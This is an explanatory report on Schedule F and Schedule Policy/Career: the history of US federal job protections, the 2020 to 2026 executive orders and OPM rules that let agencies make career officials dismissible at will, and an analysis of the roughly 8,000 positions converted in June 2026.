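# Schedule F, Schedule Policy/Career and the removal of job protection from career officials

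## How US federal job protection worked before 2020

Schedule F was a category of US federal jobs that President Donald Trump created by executive order in October 2020. It was for career officials whose work bears on policy, and it would have let agencies dismiss them at will, without the statutory procedures, a stated cause or an outside appeal. President Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before any agency had moved a job into the category. Trump revived it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and in June 2026 he placed about 8,000 positions in it. The people in those positions stood to lose protections that Congress and several presidents had built up over roughly a century.

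### Career officials, political appointees and the three services

A new president replaces very few of the people who work in the executive branch. In January 2025, about 4,000 of some 2.3 million federal employees were political appointees, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), a whistleblower-support group's court challenge to the new schedule. An administration chooses its political appointees and can dismiss them at will, and they expect to leave when it does. Nearly everyone else is a career official, who was hired on merit and expects to stay when the president changes.

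Federal law sorts civilian jobs into three services, mainly by how agencies fill them. Most employees work in the competitive service. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 overview, *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*, describes how they are traditionally hired. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the government's personnel rules, examines applicants and scores them out of 100. Those who score at least 70 go on a list, and the hiring agency receives enough of the top names to consider at least three people for each vacancy. The new employee then serves a year on probation.

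About a third of executive branch workers are in the excepted service, whose jobs are filled outside the competitive examination system. The exception concerns hiring. An agency lawyer, for example, is hired without a competitive examination, but after a qualifying period of service she has much the same protection against dismissal as a colleague who took one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions from the Competitive Service* (2024) sets out the five lettered schedules that already existed when Trump signed the 2020 order.

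| Schedule | Jobs in it | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Posts for which examinations are impractical, such as lawyers and chaplains | Yes, after a qualifying period |
| B | Posts with basic qualification standards but no competitive examination, including some policy analysts and teachers | Yes, after a qualifying period |
| C | Confidential or policy-determining posts, including most political appointees below the subcabinet | No |
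| D | Students and recent graduates | Yes, after a qualifying period |
| E | Administrative law judges, who decide cases inside agencies | Yes, under separate rules |

President Dwight Eisenhower created Schedule C in March 1953. The Civil Service Commission, which then ran the personnel system, said it wanted a clear line between career jobs and jobs that should change hands with the administration. Congress later expanded Eisenhower's wording when it denied job protection to positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". This policy exclusion is the legal basis for Schedule F.

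The Senior Executive Service ranks above the ordinary pay grades, and its managers link an agency's political leadership to its career staff. It had 6,647 members in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). Roughly half its positions are "career reserved", meaning only career appointees may hold them, because Congress wanted the public to trust the impartiality of work such as tax enforcement and contracting. Agencies may fill the other half with career or political appointees, but political appointees may not exceed 10 percent of the whole service.

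Career executives are also protected, but more weakly in some respects. An agency can remove an executive for misconduct, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the executive can appeal. An executive removed for poor performance ratings gets only an informal hearing. Once a new agency head has been in place for 120 days, the agency can reassign an executive to another job in the same commuting area on 15 days' notice, and it can remove an executive who refuses to go.

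### From the spoils system to the 1990 amendments

For much of the nineteenth century, the winning party rewarded campaign workers with federal jobs, a practice known as the spoils system. It came under strain as the federal workforce grew from 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881. In 1881 a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield. In 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required competitive examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs.

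The act did much less about removal. A superior could not dismiss a covered employee for refusing to do political work, but could otherwise dismiss freely, and the employee had nowhere to appeal. The reformers deliberately left removal mostly unrestricted, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the rule that put Schedule Policy/Career into effect. They reasoned that a party boss gains little by firing a clerk if he cannot give the vacancy to a supporter.

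That argument holds for patronage, but it does not cover a superior who wants to silence someone. According to *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015), a history by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which now hears federal employees' appeals, President William McKinley ordered in 1897 that agencies remove employees hired by examination only for just cause and on written charges, but abuses continued. In 1912 Senator Robert La Follette read into the Congressional Record the case of an employee who had been promoted a few weeks before his superiors fired him for telling the press about working conditions that had already killed four people.

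Congress passed the Lloyd-La Follette Act that year. It allowed removal from the competitive service only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service", and it required the agency to give the employee written reasons and time to answer them. It did not require a hearing, and no one outside the agency checked whether the cause was good enough. As late as 1937, the Civil Service Commission was telling employees that the appointing officer decided that question.

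The Veterans' Preference Act of 1944 gave veterans the first outside review, by letting them appeal to the Commission. Congress made the Commission's decisions binding in 1948, after agencies disregarded them. Everyone else kept the 1912 procedure, which a 1953 Senate subcommittee study called "comparatively feeble". Government accounts differ on when non-veterans gained the same rights. The Merit Systems Protection Board gives the date as 1962, when President John Kennedy issued an order on the subject, while the Office of Personnel Management puts full outside review for non-veterans in the 1970s. The wording of Kennedy's order supports the earlier date, because it promised competitive-service employees rights "identical in adverse action cases to those provided preference eligibles" (veterans and some of their relatives).

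The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 followed the scandals of the Nixon administration, whose political appointees had received advice on how to get around civil service rules. The act replaced a patchwork of statutes and orders with a single system. It assigned rulemaking to OPM, appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), and investigations of retaliation and other abuses to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). The Senate committee wanted to make firing easier, "but for the right reasons", and added that "a manager has no right to hire political bed fellows".

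The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 left a large group of excepted-service employees without appeal rights. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that one of them could not sue for back pay over a wrongful 30-day suspension, because Congress had deliberately denied such employees review. Congress responded in 1990 by extending appeal rights to most excepted-service employees, usually after two years in the job, but it kept the exclusion for policy positions.

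The administration and its critics emphasize different parts of this history. The Office of Personnel Management stresses that strong tenure came late, since employees could not appeal a removal at all for the first six decades of the merit system. It also cites *Leonard v. Douglas* (1963), in which a federal appeals court let an agency remove a man from a policy-making post because his superiors thought he was unsuited to advancing their policies. The Government Accountability Project reads the same statutes as showing that Congress repeatedly widened protection.

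The dates support both descriptions, but each description supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. For about half of the six decades OPM describes, a statute already required a cause for removal, but no one outside the agency could enforce it. Employees therefore had more protection than at-will employment gives, but less than the 1978 system gave them. The long trend towards protection does not show which jobs Congress meant to leave out when it wrote the policy exclusion in 1978 and kept it in 1990.

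### What chapters 23, 43 and 75 do

The job protection rules for federal employees are in Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Chapter 23 limits the reasons for which a superior may make personnel decisions. Section 2302 lists 14 prohibited practices, including discriminating by political affiliation, pressuring employees to take part in politics, hiring relatives, and retaliating against whistleblowers. The list applies to promotions, reassignments, pay decisions and appraisals as well as dismissals.

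An employee who suspects a prohibited practice can complain to OSC, which investigates and can ask MSPB to reverse the action or discipline the official responsible. If OSC drops a whistleblower's case, the whistleblower can take it directly to MSPB, as an airport security screener named Aquino did. He had told senior management that his supervisor's conduct endangered aviation safety. Within days the supervisor reported him for inattention, which led to his removal. MSPB found that colleagues who had committed similar offenses but were not whistleblowers had kept their jobs, and in 2014 it ordered the agency to cancel his removal.

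Chapter 43 covers poor performance. The agency must give 30 days' notice that identifies specific failures and the critical parts of the job they concern, and an official senior to the one who proposed the action must agree to it. In return, the agency needs only "substantial evidence", enough that a reasonable person could have reached its conclusion, and MSPB does not review the choice between demotion and removal. Before the 1990 amendments, only veterans and competitive-service employees could appeal under this chapter, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Actions based on unacceptable performance* (2024).

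Chapter 75 deals with misconduct, though agencies may also use it for poor performance. The U.S. Code's *Actions covered* section lists five measures: removal, suspension for more than 14 days, a cut in grade, a cut in pay, and a furlough of 30 days or less. Under Chapter 75, the agency must show that its charge is more likely true than not, and MSPB also examines whether the penalty was reasonable.

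The policy exclusion removes a job from the coverage of chapters 23 and 75 by statute. Chapter 43 has no such exception in its text, but it allows OPM to make one by regulation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains.

The Constitution adds to the protection in the statutes. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that if the law lets a government remove an employee only for cause, the job is a kind of property, and the government cannot take it without due process. At a minimum, the employee must learn the charges and have a chance to reply before losing the job. Congress does not have to limit removal to cause, but once it does, it must provide a fair procedure for deciding whether cause exists.

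### One dismissal, from notice to decision

If an agency believes that a budget analyst six years into a competitive-service job has falsified her travel claims, her case falls under chapter 75.

1. The agency sends her a written notice that it proposes to remove her, with the specific reasons, at least 30 days before the removal can take effect. It can shorten this period if it has reasonable cause to believe she committed a crime that carries a prison sentence.
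2. She has at least seven days to answer, orally and in writing, and can submit affidavits and documents. She may bring a lawyer at her own expense.
3. An official decides, and gives her the decision and its reasons in writing. That official may not rely on important new information that she has had no chance to rebut. The Congressional Research Service's *The Civil Service Reform Act*, a 2017 guide to misconduct cases, cites two rulings in which a federal appeals court found a violation of due process on that ground, one concerning the charge and the other the penalty.
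4. The removal takes effect. Only now can she appeal to MSPB, so she is already out of the job while the case runs.
5. Before MSPB the agency must prove that she did what it alleges, that her conduct bears on the efficiency of the service, and that removal is a reasonable penalty.
6. Even if the agency proves all of this, she wins if she can show that it made a harmful procedural error, acted from a prohibited motive or otherwise broke the law.

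If the employee wins her appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the board can order the agency to reinstate her with back pay and pay her attorney's fees. If she loses, she can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which will overturn the decision only if it is arbitrary, involves a legal or procedural error, or lacks substantial evidence.

Under the rules, an agency can remove a protected employee about a month after proposing to, but agencies often take longer. The Merit Systems Protection Board attributes much of the extra time to agencies' own choices, such as investigating fully before sending the notice or giving the employee more days to reply, because they want their decisions to survive an appeal.

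### Gatekeepers

These protections most affect who controls the government when they cover a gatekeeper, an official whose signature, legal opinion, data access or labor is needed before an order can take effect. For example, a career lawyer who must approve an agency head's order to cancel a group of grants might refuse because she concludes that a statute requires the agency to spend the money. If the agency head wants to pay a contractor, the payments official who must release the money might refuse because he finds that Congress never appropriated funds for the purpose.

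Neither official has the final say, because the agency head can rewrite the order, seek a second legal opinion or find someone else with access to the payment system. But the law rules out the quickest response, which is to dismiss either official that afternoon and put the same order before a successor. The agency would have to state a cause, wait out the notice period and later defend its reasons before MSPB. Chapter 23 also forbids the agency to punish anyone for "refusing to obey an order that would require the individual to violate a law".

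This protection has limits. It covers an official who refuses an unlawful order, but gives him no right to block a lawful policy he thinks unwise. He also bears some risk if he is wrong about the law. A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct she reports was illegal, but the clause on refusing orders contains no such allowance. The five measures in chapter 75 also do not include a transfer to another post at the same grade and pay. An agency could therefore move the payments official away from the payment system without the notice or appeal that a dismissal requires, and he would have to persuade OSC or MSPB that his refusal was the reason.

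## How a protected job becomes an at-will job: the orders and rules of 2020 to 2026

An agency that wants to dismiss a protected career official has to state a cause and be ready to prove it. Schedule F removed that requirement by changing the legal category of the job. The order did this without a new law from Congress, by combining two powers already in Title 5.

### Two powers already in Title 5

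Section 3302 lets the president make the rules for the competitive service, including "necessary exceptions of positions" from it, as far as "conditions of good administration warrant". The power dates from the Pendleton Act of 1883, although the notes in the U.S. Code indicate that the act only implied it and that Congress made it explicit in 1966.

Most excepted-service employees can appeal a dismissal, so excepting a job from the competitive service does not by itself put the employee's job at risk. Ending that right also requires applying the policy exclusion in section 7511(b)(2), which denies chapter 75 protections to an employee "whose position has been determined to be" of a policy character. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions; application* (2022), the president can make this determination for jobs he has excepted, and OPM can make it for jobs it has excepted. If a statute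 excepted the job, either the president or the agency head can decide.

The protection therefore depends on a decision about the job, and the statute has no definition to check that decision against. Suppose an official has spent ten years in the competitive service drafting drinking water regulations. Her job would become at-will in four steps.

1. The president finds that good administration makes it necessary to take her job out of the competitive service, and he excepts it under section 3302. She could still appeal a dismissal at this point, because she has served long enough to have that right in the excepted service.
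2. The president determines that the job has a policy-making character. Chapter 75 no longer applies to her, so she loses the notice period, the right to reply and the appeal.
3. Section 2302, with its list of prohibited practices, stops applying without any further decision. It protects only people in a "covered position", and the U.S. Code leaves out of that term any job that was excepted for its policy character "prior to the personnel action". The conversion must come before the dismissal, but the section sets no minimum interval between them.
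4. OPM excludes the job from chapter 43 by regulation.

After the fourth step, her duties, pay and office are unchanged, and no one has accused her of anything. The text of chapters 23, 43 and 75 is also unchanged.

The main legal dispute is whether Congress meant the exclusion to cover someone like her. The Trump administration reads the words as describing the character of a position, regardless of whether its occupant leaves with the president. Under Biden, OPM read the phrase as a term of art for political appointees, who had been the ones excluded in practice. The 1990 amendments give each side an argument. Congress extended appeal rights to career employees in the excepted service that year, and it would be odd if it had also meant to let a president cancel those rights by declaration. But the same act gave the president a power that was not in the 1978 text, to make the determination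 for jobs he has excepted. The Supreme Court has recognized the exclusion without defining its terms, and the Congressional Research Service finds that the Trump orders and OPM's instructions give those terms a broader meaning than earlier executive actions did.

### Executive Order 13957

Trump signed Executive Order 13957 on October 21, 2020, thirteen days before the presidential election. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Creating Schedule F in the Excepted Service* (2020), includes the finding of necessity that section 3302 requires. Trump argued that agencies needed more freedom to assess applicants' work ethic and judgment than competitive examinations allowed, and that they needed to remove poor performers from influential posts without "extensive delays or litigation".

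Schedule C already covered political appointees and had a similar definition, so Trump's order separated the two schedules by whether a post was "normally subject to change as a result of a Presidential transition". Posts whose occupants customarily resign when a new president arrives met that test, as did every post for which the White House personnel office must approve the appointment, and these stayed in Schedule C. Policy posts whose occupants normally stay on went into Schedule F, which therefore consisted of career officials by definition.

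Agency heads were to look for such posts among all their jobs with chapter 75 protection, and to give particular consideration to five kinds of duties:

- taking a substantive part in forming or advocating policy, especially by drafting regulations and guidance
- supervising attorneys
- having substantial discretion over how the agency carries out functions that the law assigns to it
- viewing, circulating or otherwise working with non-public policy proposals, while also working regularly with a senior appointee or in the agency's executive secretariat
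- negotiating with unions on the agency's behalf

The second and third items nearly describe gatekeepers. The fourth could reach people with no say over policy, because it requires only that they handle the documents and work near the right person. However, *A New Civil Service "Policy/Career" Schedule* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), reports that two days after the order, OPM told agencies that the five items were "guideposts", that matching one did not mean a job had to be converted, and that OPM kept the final decision.

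An agency head who found suitable jobs had to petition OPM to move them and explain in writing why each belonged in Schedule F. For jobs that Congress had already excepted by statute, the agency head could decide alone and publish the decision. Agencies had 90 days for a preliminary review and 210 days for a complete one, then had to repeat the review at least once a year. The 90 days ended on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

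Trump also told agencies to write internal rules against the practices that section 2302 prohibits. Agencies would have needed such rules because conversion takes a job out of section 2302. Trump did not say whether OSC would help enforce them.

### The Office of Management and Budget's list

The only agency that came close to converting its staff was the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that prepares the president's budget and reviews other agencies' regulations. A former Office of Personnel Management (OPM) official said that the administration wanted OMB to file first as an example to the rest. *Civil Service* (2022) reconstructs what happened and was published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

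On November 20, 2020, OMB petitioned to move 129 positions into Schedule F, and in January it added 11 more. On January 8, 2021, OPM approved 136 of the 140 and rejected the other four because they were traineeships. Several people can hold the same kind of position, so the 136 positions covered 415 employees, or about 68 percent of OMB's staff. Three-quarters of these employees worked in program examination, digital services or policy analysis. About 87 percent were at grade 13 or above on the government's 15-grade pay scale, but the lowest were at grade 9.

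The office that handles OMB's personnel records still had only to notify supervisors and update a database, but it was busy preparing for the incoming administration and did not finish. OMB's new leaders stopped the process on January 20. GAO found that no agency had placed any positions in Schedule F by the time Biden revoked the order.

The only other petition came from the US section of the International Boundary and Water Commission, which applies treaties with Mexico. On January 19, it asked to move five of its 234 employees. Its officials said they hoped to hire faster in remote border offices, to have people the commissioner trusted to carry out decisions, and to remove poor performers without a long process.

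Of the thirteen other agencies that responded to OPM, six said that they had no suitable jobs or no need for the exceptions, and seven said that they wanted more time. Of those seven, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had provisionally identified more than half of its positions as suitable, and four others had identified about 10 percent or less. At one agency, the head of personnel concluded that only senior managers qualified, but the agency's leaders sent the list back with instructions to read the criteria more broadly. CBS News reported that the National Treasury Employees Union had obtained documents suggesting that agencies might have reclassified office managers and specialists in human resources and cybersecurity.

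These figures come from drafts that agencies prepared in a hurry, some after the president had lost the election, so they are a poor guide to how many jobs a completed Schedule F would have contained. They are better evidence of how differently agencies could apply the criteria. Agencies using the same list of duties selected anywhere from none of their staff to more than half, and in at least one case the difference came from what the leadership wanted.

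OPM issued no regulations for Schedule F during these three months because its officials first wanted to see what problems agencies ran into. Some basic questions therefore went unanswered. For instance, agencies asked whether an employee would keep her competitive-service status while she stayed in a converted job, and OPM still had the question "under consideration" when the order ended.

### Revocation and the rule of April 2024

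Biden revoked Executive Order 13957 on January 22, 2021, his third day in office, with Executive Order 14003, and told OPM to stop processing petitions immediately. In the White House's *Executive Order Protecting the Federal Workforce* (2021), he used the terms of section 3302 to declare that Schedule F had been "unnecessary to the conditions of good administration". Trump had found the exception necessary thirteen weeks earlier. Neither president had to prove his finding before acting on it, and nothing prevented a later order from restoring Schedule F.

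The National Treasury Employees Union asked OPM in December 2022 to issue a regulation that would make it harder to bring back Schedule F. OPM proposed one in September 2023 and published the final version on April 9, 2024. *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) contains the arguments and the new text.

Under its most important provision, an employee who had earned chapter 75 rights would keep them if the government moved her, or her position, into the excepted service against her will, and after any later involuntary move. She could lose them only by voluntarily taking a job that did not carry them. This provision alone would still have let a president convert the drinking-water official's job, but only her successor would have been dismissible at will.

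OPM also gave the words of the policy exclusion a definition that no career job could meet. It covered only positions of a kind "exclusively associated with a noncareer political appointment", whose holders work closely with the president or other leading officials and have no expectation of staying beyond the administration.

The remaining provisions were procedural. Before moving jobs, an agency had to list them, document its reasons, and have its chief personnel officer certify that the move was consistent with merit principles. It also had to give employees in those jobs 30 days' written notice confirming that they kept their rights. An employee could appeal to MSPB if the agency claimed that the move had ended those rights, or if she believed that her superiors had pressured her into a "voluntary" transfer. OPM applied these rules to moves under a presidential order as well as to moves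 an agency made on its own.

OPM defended the rule by arguing that agencies could already deal adequately with an employee who refuses lawful directions, through chapters 43 and 75. Those chapters do not permit dismissal over a mere difference of opinion. OPM argued that this limit helps new political appointees, because they often lack technical knowledge and need advisers who can speak frankly without risking their jobs.

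James Sherk, who had helped draft the 2020 order in the Trump White House, took the opposite view. In *Can Biden protect the civil service from Trump?* (Bogardus, 2024), an article on the rule, he called career officials who can block policies they oppose "a massive threat to democracy". He said Democratic presidents faced the problem too, and pointed to unrest in the State Department over Biden's policy on the war in Gaza.

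Rob Shriver, OPM's deputy director, and Sherk disagreed less about the rule's durability than their tone suggested. Shriver called the rule strong. Sherk said that a revived Schedule F would not take effect until OPM had withdrawn the rule. But he expected the withdrawal to take about as long as writing the rule had, so that the rule would delay Schedule F "only by six months to a year". According to Moynihan's *A Wrench in Trump's Civil Service Purge Plans*, Sherk elsewhere called the rule a "speed bump". Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, welcomed the rule but said that Congress still needed to pass his bill to prevent a return of Schedule F.

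### Executive Order 14171

Trump restored the 2020 order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Executive Order 14171 (Federal Register, 2025) gave the old order a new date, which restarted the 90-day and 210-day reviews. It also renamed Schedule F as Schedule Policy/Career and made several substantive changes.

Trump deleted the 2020 order's paragraphs on the drawbacks of competitive examinations and allowed OPM to apply ordinary hiring procedures to the new schedule. These changes made the category easier to defend as a career service and left the rules on removal as the main practical difference between a converted job and a protected one.

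The list of duties grew by two items. One covered anyone who directly or indirectly supervises employees in the schedule. The other covered any duties the director of OPM might consider appropriate, and CRS noted that this item could substantially widen the range of jobs under review.

Under a new paragraph on loyalty, officials in the schedule "are not required to personally or politically support the current President" or the administration's policies. But they must "faithfully implement administration policies" as well as they can, within the limits of their oath to the Constitution and of the principle that executive power belongs to the president alone. Failure to do so is "grounds for dismissal".

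The administration can cite this paragraph to distinguish its schedule from the spoils system, since it covers officials' work and not their votes or opinions. CRS suggested that the wording might also be there to reduce the risk of lawsuits over free speech. It added that critics could object that the paragraph might conflict with federal employees' oath to support the Constitution. The text mentions the oath but provides no way to settle a dispute over whether an instruction violates it. An agency does not need "grounds" to dismiss an at-will employee, so the sentence on dismissal gives agencies no power that conversion had not already given them. Its practical effect is to tell officials what their superiors expect.

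The rule of April 2024 was still in force, so Trump ordered OPM to rescind every part of it that stood in the way of the new schedule. He also declared two parts "inoperative and without effect" until OPM had done so: the definition that confined the exclusion to political appointees, and the procedures for notice and appeal. He did not suspend the provisions elsewhere in the regulations that let employees who were moved keep their chapter 75 rights. Agencies could begin choosing jobs immediately, but they had no secure way to make the people in those jobs dismissible at will until OPM completed a new rulemaking.

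### The proposal of April 2025 and the final rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules, an agency must follow much the same steps to withdraw a regulation as to issue one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published its proposal on April 23, 2025. It argued that many career employees "use their positions to advance their personal political or policy preferences" instead of the elected president's agenda, and that this lets them exercise power without answering to voters. A later section examines the evidence for this claim and for the related claim that agencies cannot remove poor performers.

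The public had 45 days to respond, and OPM counted 40,500 comments. About 94 percent opposed the proposal, 5 percent supported it, and 1 percent were neutral or mixed. The 2023 proposal had drawn 4,097 comments, 67 percent of them in favor of stronger protection.

People choose whether to comment on personnel regulations, and unions and advocacy groups encourage them to do so, so neither count measures public opinion. In the earlier round, four form letters made up more than 95 percent of the opposing comments. In the later one, a single commenter who belonged to two Chicago civic groups claimed to represent 3,200 submissions. The law required OPM to consider each significant objection and give reasons for rejecting it, however many people raised it. The counts do show that opponents of conversion were far better organized, or far more worried, than its supporters.

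The Office of Personnel Management published the final rule on February 6, 2026, and it took effect on March 9. The rule removed the 2024 definition, the notice and appeal procedures, and the guarantee that employees who were moved would keep their chapter 75 rights. It also excluded policy positions from chapter 43, which completed the fourth step in the drinking-water official's case.

An employee in a converted job keeps her "competitive status", which helps her move back to a competitive-service post later. But she is no longer in the competitive service, because the current Code of Federal Regulations places anyone who holds an excepted position in the excepted service.

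This reversed an idea older than the 2024 rule. In *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), a federal appeals court held that the government still had to follow the statutory dismissal procedures for an employee whose job it had moved out of the competitive service. OPM replied that the court had been interpreting the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912, and that Congress repealed the relevant words in 1978. That is a fair point about *Roth*, which rested on the statute, but it leaves the courts to decide whether someone who has already earned protection under the 1978 law has a constitutional claim to keep it.

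In other respects the rule kept converted jobs close to ordinary career posts. Agencies must fill vacancies by the same procedure they used before the conversion, so a job from the competitive service still requires a competition. They can keep repaying student loans and paying retention bonuses under existing agreements, and they must adopt internal policies against prohibited personnel practices. OPM relied on these features to argue that the schedule remained nonpartisan, but the features mostly concern hiring, pay and benefits, and do little to restrict dismissals.

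### Why the president places the jobs

The 2020 order had OPM decide which jobs went into Schedule F, but under the amended order OPM only recommends jobs and the president decides. The regulation on the new schedule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Career positions of a confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character*, therefore lets agencies make appointments "as authorized by the President". OPM's *Creating Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, a consolidated text of the amended order, also omits the 2020 provision that let agency heads classify some jobs on their own.

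The change makes the choice of jobs harder to challenge in court. If OPM grants a petition, it has probably taken a "final agency action", and the people affected can ask a court to review it under the APA. The court can set the decision aside if the agency acted arbitrarily or failed to explain its decision. OPM lost such a case in *NTEU v. Horner* (1988), after it moved certain competitive-service jobs to Schedule B, saying that new examinations would cost too much. A federal appeals court found that OPM had not supported that claim, and held that it could except jobs from the competitive service only when this was "necessary" for "conditions of good administration".

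Courts have held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so they do not review his actions as they would an agency's. He does not have to publish a proposed list or invite comments on it, and no one can use the APA to make him justify each entry. The Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) recommendation is also less likely to count as a final action, because it decides nothing by itself. OPM cited this case law in the rule, as the Congressional Research Service reports, and stated that Trump did not need notice and comment to act by executive order.

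The administration has reasons for the arrangement besides avoiding lawsuits. Section 7511 expressly allows the president to make the determination for jobs that he himself has excepted. The arrangement also fits the administration's constitutional argument that all executive power belongs to an elected president, because voters can hold him responsible for removing the protection. Critics can reply that voters are unlikely to examine thousands of job classifications, and that a court required to read the agency's reasons would do it better.

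Courts can still review part of the arrangement, because OPM's rule is an agency action, and unions have sued over it. OPM argued that *Horner* did not apply, because this time it had explained its decision at length. But that explanation covered the schedule as a whole. The reasons for including any particular job are in an agency head's petition to OPM, and under the new arrangement a court may never get to assess them. The president made his first placements in June 2026, in Executive Order 14410.

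### How long the 2024 rule held

The dates make it possible to estimate how much time the rule of April 2024 bought.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Order of October 2020 to OPM's approval of OMB's first jobs | 79 |
| OPM's 2023 proposal to its final rule in April 2024 | 204 |
| OPM's 2025 proposal to its final rule in February 2026 | 289 |
| Order of January 2025 to the date the 2026 rule took effect | 413 |
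| Order of January 2025 to the first placements in June 2026 | 499 |

The 2024 rule accounts for only part of the 413 days. Agencies had until August 18, 2025 to complete their reviews, and the administration might have waited for them even without the rule, in which case the rule caused a delay of about 200 days. If the administration would otherwise have moved as fast as OMB and OPM did in 2020, the delay was closer to a year. One reason to prefer the lower part of this range is that OPM would probably have written some regulations for the new schedule anyway, in particular the exclusion from chapter 43. Sherk's forecast of six months to a year looks about right.

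Removing the safeguard mainly took time and work. OPM had to publish a proposal, review 40,500 comments, answer the objections in them and write a justification it could defend in court. It did not need a vote in Congress or the commenters' agreement. The administration had enough time for this because it began on its first day, with four years ahead of it.

The same delay would have mattered much more in 2020. Trump signed the first order 91 days before his term ended, and OPM later took 289 days, from proposal to publication, to rescind the 2024 rule. If a similar rule had existed in 2020, OPM could not have rescinded it in time to make way for OMB's list before the inauguration. Such a rule gives officials good protection late in a president's term but rather little early on.

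A conversion is also easier to undo than it was to carry out. Because the 2026 rule leaves placement to the president, a successor could take every job out of the schedule by executive order on his first day, much as Biden did with Schedule F in 2021, and have OPM restore the 2024 protections afterwards. Biden's order fully restored the previous arrangement because no one had yet been converted, but a later order would not by itself reinstate officials whom agencies had dismissed in the meantime.

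## Which jobs were converted

On June 3, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which moved about 8,000 career officials into Schedule Policy/Career. In the Federal Register text, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), Trump determined both that every position listed in an appendix has a policy character and that good administration requires removing them all from the competitive service. Agencies had seven days to notify the affected employees and change their records. The order also adjusted severance pay and set up bonuses for the new schedule.

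The conversion applies to the position, so whoever holds the job next will be at-will too. An agency cannot reverse the conversion by renumbering the job or moving it to another office.

### The numbers

The figure of 8,000 comes from administration officials who briefed reporters on the day of the signing. They said about 97 percent of those affected were "senior leaders" or at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, according to Government Executive's *Trump signs order moving thousands of federal employees into Schedule F* (2026). Officials said most of the remaining roughly 240 people, who were in lower grades, worked at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had come closest to converting its staff in 2020.

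When the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published its final rule in February 2026, it estimated that the schedule would cover about 50,000 employees, or 2 percent of the workforce, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump Admin Moves to Reclassify 50,000 Federal Workers* (2026). The first list contained just under a sixth of that number.

As a share of the workforce, 8,000 people are very few: about 0.3 percent of the 2.3 million employees of January 2025. They look like far more beside the political appointees, who were previously the main group an administration could dismiss at will. Adding 8,000 career officials to about 4,000 appointees makes 12,000, which triples the number. Adding 50,000 would make 54,000, or 13.5 times as many as before. (These totals leave out new employees on probation, who also have little protection.)

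No one outside the government can check the official figures against the appendix, as Defense One's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026) pointed out. The appendix lists job titles and position description numbers, which refer to internal documents setting out each job's duties, but it doesn't give grades or headcounts. The State Department told its staff that the order covered 100 of its positions but didn't say how many people held them.

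In a July letter published by the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026), more than 50 Democratic members of Congress asked Trump for the missing counts of converted employees by agency, occupation and grade, and for the written justifications that agencies had sent to OPM. They requested a response by July 31. In mid-August, officials' statements and the appendix were still the only public record of who had been converted, according to Government Executive's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026).

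### What the appendix contains

The best public analysis of the list is *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) by Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. Bednar turned the titles and description numbers in the 229-page appendix into a dataset and counted the positions by agency. He found more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. The Department of Defense had the most, followed by Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce.

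Large agencies generally had more positions on the list, but there were exceptions. OMB had 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

Bednar warns against treating position counts as employee counts, because several people can work under the same position description. Across the government, 8,000 employees in 4,800 positions comes to about 1.7 people per position, but the average can be much higher in a particular agency. The 136 OMB positions that OPM approved in January 2021 covered 415 people, or about three each. If OMB's 137 positions in 2026 also averaged three people each, they would cover about four-fifths of its staff, while at one person each they would cover about a quarter. The true share is probably between the two, but the appendix doesn't contain enough information to narrow the range. The uncertainty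 matters less for Agriculture, where even three people per position would come to only 0.3 percent of the department's employees.

Part of the contrast arises because Agriculture, unlike OMB, employs many people to inspect food and manage forests. Some of it may also come from how broadly each agency's leaders read the criteria, since the 2020 reviews showed that agencies could apply the same criteria very differently.

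Officials said the list covered heads of offices and divisions, regional officers, program managers, advisers, people who help write regulations, and lawyers who help shape policy. It also included senior personnel officers and people who make grants. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reported that the list also covered agencies' information technology chiefs and their deputies.

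Bednar's analysis largely agrees with this description, but he concluded that the list was aimed more at agencies' internal operations, including procurement, personnel and budgets, than at policymaking. The most common words in the job titles were managerial ones, such as "supervisory", "manager" and "director", and there were many lawyers and personnel officers. He also found scientists on the list, including epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, whose titles did not indicate what policy they worked on.

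The entries for Agriculture fit his conclusion. Of the 81, only six have "policy" in the title. Sixteen refer to budgets, grants or human resources, and another 21 are for program managers of some kind. By contrast, about half of the 29 entries for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, have "policy" in the title. Most of those are for export policy analysts.

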